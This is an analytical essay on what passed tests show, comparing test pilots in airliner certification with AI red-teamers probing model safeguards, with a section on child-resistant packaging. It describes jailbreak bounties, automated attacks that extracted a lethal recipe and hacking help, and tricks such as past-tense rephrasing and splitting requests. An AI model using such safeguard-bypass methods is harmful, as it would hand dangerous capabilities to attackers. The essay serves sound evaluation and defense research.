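# Test Pilots and AI Red-Teamers: What a Passed Test Shows When the Tester Stands In for Someone Else

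## What test pilots and AI red-teamers are asked to show

A test pilot is trained to assess aircraft and flies the tests used to show that a design meets the safety rules. A red-teamer is a person or program that deliberately attacks an AI system to find out whether someone could make it cause harm. Both stand in for other people. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that ordinary airline pilots, and not only its test pilots, can handle a new airliner. A company that pays people to attack its AI model wants to know whether malicious users could make it cause harm after release. Test pilots are usually more skilled than the pilots they represent, while red-teamers may be less skilled than the most capable malicious users.

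### An engine cut and a bug bounty

When an engine fails during the take-off run, the engines on the other side keep pushing and the aircraft swings towards the failed engine. The pilot holds it straight with the rudder. A rudder needs air flowing past it, so below a certain speed even full rudder is too weak to keep the aircraft straight. Engineers call that speed the minimum control speed on the ground, or VMCG.

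In *Minimum control speed tests on A380*, a 2011 article in Airbus's safety magazine, Lelaie explained how a crew measures VMCG, the minimum control speed on the ground. The pilot in the left-hand seat accelerates with all engines at maximum thrust and the nose-wheel steering disconnected to imitate a wet runway. At an agreed speed, the pilot on the right shuts down an outer engine. The left-hand pilot uses the rudder to keep the sideways drift as small as possible, then completes the take-off. They repeat the run with the shutdown at slightly lower speeds, usually making about six runs in all, until the aircraft drifts 30 feet (roughly nine metres). The shutdown speed on that run is, by definition, the VMCG.

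The A380's first session, on 30 March 2006, went badly. Airbus had predicted a VMCG of 122 knots, and the crew began at a cautious 132, where the aircraft should have drifted two metres at most but drifted 15. At 136 knots it drifted 18 metres, though the extra speed should have reduced the drift. Airbus changed the flight controls so that the rudders moved faster and the panels on one wing added drag on the side where the pilot needed it, and by June the aircraft was performing as planned. The official figure, 119 or 121 knots depending on the engine thrust the customer chooses, came from a September flight with a pilot from the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), at the controls.

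To pass this test, the pilot must keep the aircraft within 30 feet of the runway centerline at the stated speed and get it into the air. Lelaie notes that the pilot's reaction time is about 0.6 seconds, and that a tenth of a second more or less can move the VMCG by one or two knots. The official speed therefore depends partly on the reflexes of one pilot who knew an engine was about to stop.

In June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released a model called Claude Fable 5. The underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so the company added safeguards, measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Before the launch it also ran a bug bounty, offering money to anyone who found and reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets the model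 to answer most harmful requests in a field. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, drawing on the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, reported about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, but no universal one.

The models pass this test if the testers fail. The two narrow successes did not change that outcome, because Anthropic's reported result was that no universal method had been found. Quartz (2026), citing the company, reported that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside organisations spent thousands of hours testing the models before launch and found no universal jailbreak either. However, according to the website Anti-Abuse, the British institute made progress towards one during a short initial testing window, so a model can pass even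 if testers were getting closer to a jailbreak when time ran out.

### Who certifies an airliner, and who flies it

Before a new airliner can enter service, an aviation authority must approve its design by issuing a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. The manufacturer must *show* that the design complies with the rules, partly by analysis and simulation and partly by flying. The authority then *finds* compliance, meaning that it examines the evidence and accepts it. Airbus' *Flight Test Videos* lists stalls, maximum-energy braking, natural icing and flutter (a dangerous vibration of the structure) among the typical flight tests. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), a guide from an aircraft manufacturers' trade association, separates the evaluations a company runs during design from the formal tests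 near the end. A formal test needs equipment that matches the final design, and the authority's people attend. The two roles can overlap, because an authority can delegate some of its powers to a manufacturer's own test pilots, who then make findings of compliance on its behalf.

GAMA sorts these pilots into three broad groups. The manufacturer's pilots include development test pilots, who fly a new type before anyone else is qualified to. They also include production test pilots, who check each finished aircraft as it leaves the factory, as well as instructors and demonstration pilots. The authority's pilots have flown many types from many manufacturers and judge whether a design meets the minimum standard. Operational pilots, or line pilots, fly an airline's scheduled flights.

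Development test pilots and line pilots differ in training and knowledge as well as hours flown. A test pilot has typically graduated from a test pilot school, where students fly several types of aircraft and learn to measure handling and performance. Many also study workload, fatigue and the design of controls so that they can notice where a cockpit might lead a pilot to make mistakes. They know the particular aircraft unusually well, often because they have worked with its engineers since the early drawings. A line pilot normally first encounters the aircraft as a finished product, in a training course, but knows how an airline actually uses it, including the airline's routes, checklists and procedures. GAMA calls line pilots the closest available proxy for the eventual users. It reserves the word "naïve" for participants who have not yet flown the new design, and considers this a point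 in their favor.

These categories overlap. Some test pilots spent years at airlines first, and GAMA thinks they can be good surrogates for line pilots. Test pilots also learn to consider how an ordinary, less skilled pilot would respond. American regulations require this judgement too, because certain manoeuvres must be possible "without exceptional piloting skill" (Federal Aviation Administration, *14 CFR Ch. I*, 2024).

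### How companies test an AI model before release

Developers release most AI models without any equivalent of the type certificate. They do test the models, using several methods to answer different questions.

The simplest test is a fixed set of questions or requests that testers put to every model. Some sets contain hostile prompts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, AdvBench, which has 500 of them. Developers also keep private sets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such scores are easy to repeat and compare. Their weakness is that a real attacker who is refused will change the question.

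Capability tests measure what a model could do if it tried to help. Safeguards interfere with that measurement, so testers prefer a version with fewer of them. Anthropic has such a version because it releases its top models in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation describes Fable, for general use, and Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. The cybersecurity scores for the current generation in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* are for Mythos 5.2, which scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. A high score of this kind is a reason to have safeguards, but it doesn't show whether they work.

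Red-teaming tests whether they hold. The practice comes from military war-gaming, where, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recount, a red team thought like the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. It then spread to computer security, and from there to AI development. For an AI model, the enemy may be one of the company's own employees, a contractor, a government employee or a stranger on the internet.

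A company's own team usually tests a model first, and much of that work is now automated. SC Media reported that in one of Anthropic's internal exercises, an automated attacker had up to 400 exchanges with the model and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5 and 56.6% on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic pointed out that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyberattacks. Outside specialists and bug bounty participants test next, and bounties can stay open after release. Anthropic now takes reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

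Government teams are now among the most persistent attackers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute's red team asking an AI system for a lethal recipe. The system refused, so the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced the recipe. The same team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

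### What the attackers are up against

Safeguards come in layers. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests and answers that look harmful; on Fable 5, a blocked request goes to a weaker model instead. Anthropic also lists controls on who gets access and later monitoring for patterns of misuse. A classifier may still stop a red-teamer who gets past the refusals, and one who gets past both in a test account may be doing something that would get a real account closed.

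Because there are layers, jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests the company had blocked as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everybody until the end of the month. Anthropic argued that this was a minor jailbreak, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Comparing the model with others is a sensible test, although the company was judging a flaw in its own product. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the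 technique in over 99% of cases. By Anthropic's account, the earlier pass still stood because nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the model had come through all that testing with a flaw that alarmed a government.

Whether such a hole matters depends on who might use it. A threat model states who the attackers are, what they want, and what skill, time, money and access they have. Safeguards can be adequate against a bored teenager with a free account and hopeless against a criminal gang with a budget. Anthropic gave part of its threat model when it said, as quoted by SecurityWeek, that it expected motivated adversaries, including people who could make money from cyberattacks. Without a threat model, readers can't tell which attackers a red-team result covers, just as they can't tell from "flyable by pilots" which pilots could fly the aircraft.

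### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research review with more than 100 expert contributors and advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. According to the report, the main advantage of red-teaming over fixed tests is that the team can design its attacks around a particular system and search for the worst case.

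Bengio and colleagues state that when a red team identifies no risks, it does not follow that the risks are low. Earlier research found that bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. The result also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get, and whether the model has tools to use. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives reproducible results. Bengio and colleagues also note that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training. This takes no great skill, but a competent team could miss it if nobody thought to try it.

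Flight testing also has arbitrary parts. Lelaie admits that some of the rules for minimum control speeds are "rather strange" and that he cannot see the logic behind them, but he trusts them because an enormous number of flight hours on all kinds of aircraft has borne them out. AI developers have no such record. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, and they note that companies' safety frameworks, unlike aviation's risk management, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Red teams have no equivalent of the 30-foot line on the runway. A red team stops when it runs out of time or money, and somebody then decides how much it means that the team found nothing more.

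That decision depends largely on three features of the tester. Competence is the tester's skill and knowledge, measured against those of the person represented. Effort is the time, the number of attempts and the money or computing power that the tester uses before stopping. Incentives are what the tester stands to gain or lose by finding a flaw or missing it. Competence is harder to judge than it looks because it seldom consists of a single skill. In its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic treats expertise in hacking and expertise in manipulating AI models as separate, and a person can have plenty of one and none of the other. Similarly, a pilot can have a test pilot's skill without a line pilot's familiarity with the daily routine, or the reverse.

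An EASA pilot kept an A380 within 30 feet of its line, and participants in a bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts. But the EASA pilot will not be flying the passengers, and the people who most want to misuse Fable 5 may never have entered the bounty. This raises the question of what a passed test can show about the people the testers stand in for.

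## Why a pass means different things for users and for attackers

One person's test result is evidence about another person only if something connects them, and for pilots and attackers that connection is skill. A skilled pilot is more likely than a poor one to keep control after an engine failure, and a skilled attacker is more likely to get past an AI model's safeguards. But the aircraft manufacturer wants pilots to succeed, while the AI developer wants attackers to fail, so a skilled tester makes the aircraft test more lenient and the AI test stricter.

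### The argument

More skilled pilots are more likely to cope with any given task, such as staying on the runway after an engine failure. The manufacturer's claim covers everyone an airline may legally let fly the plane, so it holds if the weakest qualified pilot copes often enough.

An attacker's chance of success also rises with capability. The developer's claim covers every attacker in its threat model, so it depends on the strongest one. If that attacker fails often enough, weaker ones will too.

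Common sense supports both premises. Accidents, especially those of the Boeing 737 MAX, are evidence that expert pilots behave differently from line pilots, and the premise about attackers has experimental support. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared more than 600 attacker-target pairings in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used AI models on both sides so that the same exam could measure the general ability of each. They also removed the attacking models' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early models in Meta's Llama family were exceptions, resisting attacks much better than their exam scores would suggest. The models tested are now old, but there is no obvious reason why the general pattern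 should have changed.

With P standing for probability, the two safety claims are:

- **Aircraft:** P(weakest line pilot copes) ≥ the level required
- **Safeguards:** P(strongest attacker succeeds) ≤ the level tolerated

Neither the weakest line pilot nor the strongest attacker takes the test. For their stand-ins, the premises give:

- P(test pilot copes) ≥ P(weakest line pilot copes)
- P(red-teamer succeeds) ≤ P(strongest attacker succeeds)

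The line about red-teamers assumes that the threat model includes somebody better than the red team, which a developer can seldom rule out.

The manufacturer needs to know that even the weakest pilot is likely to cope, but the test pilot's record sets only an upper limit on that pilot's chance, since the weakest pilot is no more likely to cope than the test pilot. The developer needs to know that even the strongest attacker is unlikely to succeed, but the red team's record sets only a lower limit on that attacker's chance, since the strongest attacker is at least as likely to succeed as the red team.

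Bad results still carry over to the people the tester stands in for, in a way that good results don't. If a test pilot can't control the aircraft, a weaker pilot can't be expected to, and if a mediocre red-teamer gets past the safeguards, a better attacker can too.

| | The tester succeeds at the task | The tester fails at the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Test pilot, better than line pilots** | The aircraft passes. Weaker pilots may still fail. | The aircraft does not pass. Weaker pilots would fail too, so the result is decisive. |
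| **Red-teamer, weaker than the strongest attacker** | The safeguards do not pass. Stronger attackers would succeed too, so the result is decisive. | The safeguards pass. Stronger attackers may still succeed. |

A single failure is not always decisive. A test pilot can have a bad day, so one failed run is a reason to fly another, as the A380 crew did. A jailbreak is easier to confirm because the red-teamer can resend the same prompts.

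The table also assumes that the harm is rare and that a single success is too many. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example where harm is common. One model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, and a tester sends 520 prompts to one of them without knowing which it is. The worse model should give about five harmful answers, so seeing none is good evidence that the tester has the safer model, and seeing only one still favours the safer model. In this example, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean record only when the harm is rarer than about one prompt in 750. Rude answers might be more common than that, but help with weapons is probably rarer, and the asymmetry holds when harm is that rare.

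### Choosing a tester on the safe side

A cautious test needs a tester who is less skilled than the users or more skilled than the attackers. If a pilot weaker than any line pilot can handle the aircraft, line pilots should be able to handle it too. If a red-teamer stronger than any attacker in the threat model can't break the AI system, those attackers should fail too. With such testers, a pass is strong evidence, but a failed test leaves the question open, since an ordinary line pilot might have managed where the weaker one did not.

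*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could test an AI model's safeguards using people who stand in for attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns a "novice", someone with little or no experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. The contractors only have to be better at jailbreaking than the novices they represent, so they don't need the skill of a government's hackers.

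Testers can also be given advantages other than skill over a real attacker. Clymer and colleagues let the red team tackle the dangerous requests in any order and look for the easiest, although a real attacker would need the answers in the order the project requires. The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts, but lets them continue and adds the delay a ban would have caused to their total time. The testers can also submit answers repeatedly and learn each time how good the answer was. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a bad actor might put in much more effort.

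A test this strict can fail a product that is safe enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. Their method also depends on a threat model that includes only novice attackers. A company worried about an intelligence service would have to hire a red team more skilled than that service, which may not be possible.

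### Ten flights, and twenty testers against a crowd

Suppose that a test pilot copes with a certain emergency 99.9% of the time and a weak line pilot copes 90% of the time. The aircraft passes if the test pilot copes in all ten trials. Assume that the result of one trial doesn't change the odds of the next. The test pilot's chance of a perfect record is then 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%. The aircraft will almost surely pass, although the weak pilot would fail in one such emergency in ten.

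More flying by the same pilot hardly helps, because the test pilot has a 90% chance of a perfect record even over 100 trials. If the designers changed the aircraft so that weak pilots coped 99% of the time, the test pilot would probably still get ten out of ten, so the score would not show the improvement. Testing with a weak pilot would be far more informative. With the original design, that pilot has only a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure, and 29 trials would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

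Suppose a red team has 20 people, each with a 2% chance of breaking an AI model's safeguards. If their results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail and the model passes is 0.98^20, or about 67%. After release, 50,000 people attack the model, each with only a 0.01% chance of success. If their results are also independent, at least one succeeds about 99% of the time, and on average five do.

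Every attacker in this example was 200 times less likely to succeed than any of the testers, so the result doesn't depend on any attacker being highly skilled. When one success is enough to do the damage, a large crowd of weak attackers is as dangerous as a single very capable one. For N attackers with the same chance p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If their chances differ but have the same average, at least one success is even more likely. In the extreme case, where five of the 50,000 are certain to succeed and the rest cannot, the average is still 0.01%, but the probability of at least one success is 100%.

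The same arithmetic applies to requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test a model with hundreds or thousands of requests, whereas a released model handles billions a day. To predict rare failures from a small test, they estimated the probability that each prompt would draw out a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. The highest of those probabilities rose regularly as the number of prompts grew, so they could extend the trend. From 900 prompts they predicted the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A test that produces no harmful answers can therefore still show that some are likely at a larger scale. But Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source, and their simulated attackers could not adapt to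 the model's answers, as real attackers do.

These figures depend heavily on the testers being independent. Twenty testers who trained together and try the same tricks are closer to one tester than to twenty. At worst, they all succeed or all fail together, and the chance that they all fail rises from 67% to 98%. Kaur shows that this kind of correlation always makes a false all-clear more likely, and counts an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, as having run only one trial. By that standard, the 100,000 attempts in the bounty on Fable 5 amount to far fewer than 100,000 trials. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, which is one way to reduce shared blind spots.

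Attackers copy one another's ideas too. If the 50,000 attackers amounted to only 500 independent ones, the chance of at least one success would fall from 99% to about 5%. Nobody knows how many independent attackers a real model faces. A crowd spread over many countries and languages is presumably more varied than one hired team, but less varied than its size suggests.

### Floors, ceilings and copied methods

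Line pilots must meet a minimum standard of skill, because they need a licence, airlines train them on each type of aircraft, and examiners check them regularly. A manufacturer could therefore identify the "weakest qualified pilot", at least roughly, and put that person in a simulator.

Attackers' skill has no known upper limit. They need no licence, and the best of them have good reason to stay hidden. Panfilov and colleagues warn that as freely downloadable models improve, they become better tools for attacking AI systems already in use. An attacker can therefore be more capable next year without having learned anything. From the same trends, the researchers also forecast that human red-teamers, whose ability stays roughly constant, will succeed less often as models become more capable. A developer could mistake that decline for better safeguards when attackers with better tools are not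 having the same difficulty.

Only the threat model limits the attacker's assumed money and expertise, and someone chooses that limit. One threat model, for example, assumes a novice with less than $30,000. This choice makes the safety claim testable by excluding anyone richer or more expert.

Even that limit is weaker when attackers can copy a method someone else found. A test pilot can't pass on years of practice. A manual can describe stall recovery in a paragraph, but a line pilot still has to practise it before doing it reliably with alarms sounding. Clymer and colleagues count a method as a universal jailbreak only if applying it is automatic or trivially easy, so these methods are much easier to pass on than a pilot's skill. An expert may need weeks to find one, but once it is public, a novice can use it in minutes with hardly any skill.

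A claim about novices can therefore fail because of someone the threat model leaves out, even if that person means no harm. Clymer and colleagues expect this to happen, since far more people can look for jailbreaks after release than before it, and some will share what they find. The developer they describe keeps testing while the model is in use. Its red team can search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could, and the developer has a month to respond to a growing danger. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, using parameters that were only illustrative, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because a novice would need a long time to turn the model's help into large-scale harm. They accept that a month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days.

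Developers can also read a public attack method and block it, whereas a pilot's lack of skill has no such quick fix. Anthropic blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5.

### Child-resistant packaging

A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle has to keep small children out and let adults in. Both halves of the argument apply to it, with the children as attackers and the adults as users. American regulators test the cap with both groups rather than with experts who stand in for them.

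The test is in section 1700.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* rules, as they stood in June 2026. In the child test, 50 to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months work in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. An adult hands each child a package and asks the child to try to open it. The children can bang it, pry at it, talk about it and watch each other. After five minutes, the adult opens another package in front of them without explaining how. If a child hasn't tried biting the package, the adult adds, "you can use your teeth if you want to". The children then have another five minutes to try.

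To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children in the first five minutes, before the demonstration, and at least 80% over the full ten minutes. Testing begins with 50 children. The package passes at once if no more than three get in during the first five minutes and no more than five by the end. It fails if 11 get in during the first five minutes or 15 by the end. If the result falls in between, another 50 children are tested, up to a maximum of 200. Three openings among 50 children is 6%, well below the 15% allowed, so a package has to do better to pass on a small sample.

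The adult panel has 100 people aged 50 to 70, half of them at least 60 and 70% of them women. They have five minutes to open one package, then a minute to open and properly close an identical one. At least 90 must succeed at both. Anyone who can't open the first package is given two ordinary ones to open and close, and those who can't do that don't count towards the 100. This sets a minimum level of ability for the panel, somewhat as a licence does for pilots.

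The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced a test panel of adults aged 18 to 45 with the present, older one. The Commission's data show why. Among the younger adults, 95.3% and 92.5% succeeded with the two hardest packages, enough for both to pass. Among people aged 51 to 70, the figures were 79.8% and 76.8%, so both would have failed. The Commission said the old panel represented only "the most able half of the population", which is the same fault as having a test pilot stand in for line pilots.

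Those false passes put children at risk, because a child-resistant cap doesn't protect children when adults leave it off. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left such a cap off, and 42% of them gave difficulty as the reason.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission also worried that the new panel could become too capable over time. It rejected a proposal to exclude adults who gave up within two minutes, because people who give up in a test probably give up at home too. It also advised against returning too often to the same groups of volunteers, because people who had failed before might decline to take part again, leaving only those who were good at opening packages.

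Some commenters wanted the child test to use two-year-olds, who were involved in almost half of the poisonings. The Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected this because it would leave older children unprotected. But the law protects children until they turn five, and the test panel stops at 51 months. The Commission acknowledged that the missing children, aged 52 to 59 months, are the most capable in the group at risk, so this test, too, leaves out the strongest attackers.

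The gap matters less for child-resistant packaging because the law never required packaging that keeps out every child. With millions of bottles in use, some child will open almost any design. That is terrible for the child, but it doesn't help children in other homes open theirs. Even after the test's demonstration shows children a method to copy, the rule allows only five percentage points more of them to open the package. By contrast, once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, nearly everyone who tries it might succeed.

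An aircraft manufacturer can follow the regulator's example and invite line pilots into a simulator, but an AI developer can't recruit a representative sample of the criminals it worries about, so it will always need stand-ins.

### When skill is more than one thing

The most serious objection is that the argument ranks everyone on a single scale of skill, when skill can't be ranked that way. A panel of locksmiths would know far more about closures than any four-year-old, but might never think to bite the cap. Similarly, an expert pilot may never make the mistake that gets a novice into trouble, and so never find out how the aircraft responds to it.

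AI attackers also have different strengths. Panfilov and colleagues note that people often miss strange-looking inputs that automated attacks discover. But people came up with tricks that automated methods don't naturally produce, such as dividing a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. In their experiments, an attacking model's scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted its success better than its scores in science and engineering. If this is also true of people, a persuasive person who knows no chemistry may be more likely than a brilliant chemist to get a dangerous recipe from a model.

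The two inequalities can therefore fail for particular people. A red-teamer's success is still just as informative, because it never depended on a ranking. It shows that there is a way through the safeguards, which somebody else can use. A test pilot's failure becomes slightly less conclusive. A weaker pilot might cope where an expert fails, perhaps because the expert has habits from another aircraft. But a manufacturer would need very good evidence to argue that ordinary pilots could handle an aircraft that its own test pilot could not.

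A pass is even weaker evidence if novices make mistakes that experts never make, because a test pilot could fly thousands of trials without encountering the mistake that matters. Choosing a red-teamer who is more skilled overall than the attacker doesn't guarantee that the attacker would fail too, unless the red-teamer is at least as good at everything that might help, including subject knowledge, persuasion and the use of automated tools. A varied team comes closer to meeting that condition than one outstanding red-teamer does. Clymer and colleagues recommend recruiting many kinds of people, partly through a bug bounty, so that the red team tries a wide enough range of methods.

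Testing the real users or attackers avoids the ranking problem, because nobody has to decide beforehand which skills count. But the tester may still have to prompt them. Children who bite packages at home are less likely to do it in front of an unfamiliar adult, so the rule has the tester tell them they can use their teeth.

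## How flight-test rules correct for the test pilot's skill

Test pilots fly the performance and handling tests of a new airliner, although the manufacturer could use ordinary airline crews, much as American regulators test medicine bottles on children and older adults. The rules correct for the test pilots' skill by restricting how they may fly, making them wait before reacting to an emergency, lengthening the measured distances afterwards and limiting how hard they may have to push or pull the controls. Test pilots also rate how difficult a task was, because a pilot can succeed at a task and still find it hard. These ratings are expert opinion, unlike delays and distances, which anyone with the data can check.

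### "Not exceptional" and "average"

The current American rules for airliners are in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* (1964), the official online text of a code issued that year and amended many times since. Section 25.143 requires that a pilot can move smoothly from one flight condition to another "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", even if an engine suddenly fails. Under section 25.125, the landings that crews fly to measure landing distance "may not require exceptional piloting skill or alertness". Section 25.672 covers automatic systems, such as those that help keep the aircraft stable. If one fails, the pilot must be able to counter the initial effects without exceptional skill or strength.

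Section 25.101(h) sets a different standard, which applies to the manufacturer's procedures for taking off, stopping, landing and abandoning a landing. Crews "of average skill" must be able to carry them out consistently in service, and the procedures must allow for any delays that "may reasonably be expected". The matching paragraphs in the European rules, CS-25, have the same numbers and nearly the same wording.

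The two standards, read literally, protect different pilots. If 100 line pilots are ranked by skill and the best ten count as exceptional, a manoeuvre that only the best 20 can fly does not require exceptional skill, because ten of those 20 are not exceptional. The other 80 pilots would still fail at it. If the pilot ranked fiftieth must be able to fly it, far more people are safe, but half the pilots are less skilled than that pilot. Neither standard ensures that the weakest qualified pilot can fly the manoeuvre, though the manufacturer's safety claim depends on that pilot.

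In its *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), which describes acceptable ways of meeting the rules, the Federal Aviation Administration reads section 25.143 less literally. It interprets the section to mean that pilots can fly the manoeuvres "smoothly with average piloting skill", which removes most of the difference between the two standards. "Average" here probably means ordinarily competent, not exactly in the middle of a ranking. The word "consistently" also helps, because a procedure that an average crew gets right nine times in ten would not meet the rule. The words "alertness" and "strength" protect good pilots who are tired at the end of a long night or physically small.

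These phrases date back to at least 1957, when the rules for the first jet airliners required procedures suited to "crews of average skill". The present rules still include no way to measure that skill. Regulators rely widely on the idea of exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The FAA's *Human Factors* page lists its use for take-off, rejected take-off, landing, minimum control speed and several kinds of stability.

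### Flying like an airline pilot, and flying badly

A strong, quick pilot could make an aircraft look better than it is by pulling the nose up harder than any airline pilot would. The FAA therefore bars "exceptional piloting techniques" that would produce "unrealistic takeoff distances". The test pilot must follow the procedure the manufacturer will later give airlines. In the usual landing tests, the pilot aims for a three-degree descent at the normal approach speed and may not push the nose down in the last 50 feet. The aircraft should be descending at no more than six feet (1.8 metres) per second on average when it touches down, and the pilot may not brake until all the main wheels are firmly on the ground.

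Test pilots also have to make deliberate mistakes in some take-offs. With all engines running, the pilot raises the nose up to ten knots too early, once at a rapid rate and once going two degrees beyond the normal angle. These mistakes must not lengthen the take-off by more than 1%, or 25 metres in a 2,500-metre take-off. The pilot then takes off with the trim set wrongly, so that the nose tends to rise by itself or is hard to raise, and judges whether the aircraft is still safe.

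If a stall warning goes off during one of these take-offs, the FAA does not accept the result, even if the test pilot could have flown on. It presumes that a line pilot would recover aggressively instead of holding the planned climb. An airliner at its normal landing speed must also be able to bank 40 degrees in a turn without a stall warning, partly to allow for "piloting imprecision", such as rolling further than intended.

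These tests come closest to putting a poor pilot in the cockpit. They are useful because they measure the effects of a pilot's mistakes, but they cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to include.

### Making the pilot wait

A test pilot usually knows that something is about to fail. When the crew cuts the fuel to an engine during the climb, the FAA therefore has the pilot wait two seconds after recognising the failure before responding, to imitate someone who wasn't expecting it. The aircraft swings and rolls during the wait. The pilot must then be able to recover without banking more than 45 degrees and without touching the engine or trim controls.

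When the autopilot malfunctions in the climb, cruise or descent, the test pilot waits three seconds before taking control. In a turn the wait is one second, presumably because a pilot who is turning the aircraft is already paying attention. The FAA states that the delay simulates how long a line pilot would need to take control. In the three-second test, neither the malfunction nor the recovery may make the people on board weightless, double their apparent weight or take the aircraft past its speed limit.

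The two-second and three-second waits both begin when the test pilot notices the problem. A pilot who is expecting a failure will notice it quickly, so the waits allow for a slow response more than for slow recognition. A three-second wait does not make up for the ten seconds a line pilot might need to realise that the autopilot is misbehaving.

Some tests don't require the pilot to wait before reacting. In the A380's tests of engine cuts on the runway, the pilot's own reaction time directly affected the official minimum control speed.

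### Distance added after the test

In a rejected take-off, the pilot abandons the take-off and tries to stop on the remaining runway. The pilot must begin to stop by the time the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, because if it is going any faster, it may run off the end. The manufacturer publishes an accelerate-stop distance, which is the length of runway needed to reach V1 and then stop.

To work out the published distance, engineers time how long test pilots take to respond to an engine failure. Company and FAA pilots both take part, and they keep their feet on the rudder pedals so that they aren't already poised over the brakes. If the first response comes in less than a second, the FAA has the engineers count it as one second, so a test pilot's unusually quick reactions can't shorten the distance.

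The engineers also time the later actions, typically closing the throttles and raising the spoilers, panels that reduce the wing's lift and put more weight on the wheels. If there is a fourth action, they add one second to its measured time, or two if one crew member has to tell another to do it. They then add the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at V1, which is about 154 metres at 150 knots in still air at sea level.

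The two-second addition is law, unlike the one-second minimum, which is guidance. A manufacturer can't reduce the addition by fitting automatic spoilers, even though they leave the pilot with less to do.

### How the delays changed

An appendix to the FAA's guide traces the history of these allowances. Until 1978, the rules defined V1 as the speed at which an engine failed, as if the pilot noticed at the same instant. No crew can notice a failure instantly, and the definition contradicted the requirement to allow for delays. In practice, officials treated V1 as the speed at which the pilot recognised the failure. They allowed at least one second for recognition and an extra second for each later action, and assumed that the aircraft did not slow down during those extra seconds.

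In March 1978, an amendment defined the speed at which the engine fails separately from V1. Manufacturers had to assume that the aircraft kept accelerating for two seconds after V1 before the pilot did anything. They also had to calculate a distance for stopping with all engines running, because many crews had rejected take-offs for reasons other than an engine failure.

In March 1998, another amendment replaced those two seconds of acceleration with the distance covered in two seconds at a steady V1, which is still the rule. This was more lenient, but the amendment made other parts of the calculation stricter, requiring manufacturers to assume fully worn brakes and publish distances for wet runways as well as dry ones.

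Suppose an aircraft at 150 knots is speeding up by two metres per second every second, and its brakes can slow it by three metres per second every second. In another two seconds of acceleration it would travel 158 metres, and its higher speed would add about 106 metres to the braking distance. The 1978 rule would add about 264 metres in total, compared with 154 under the 1998 rule.

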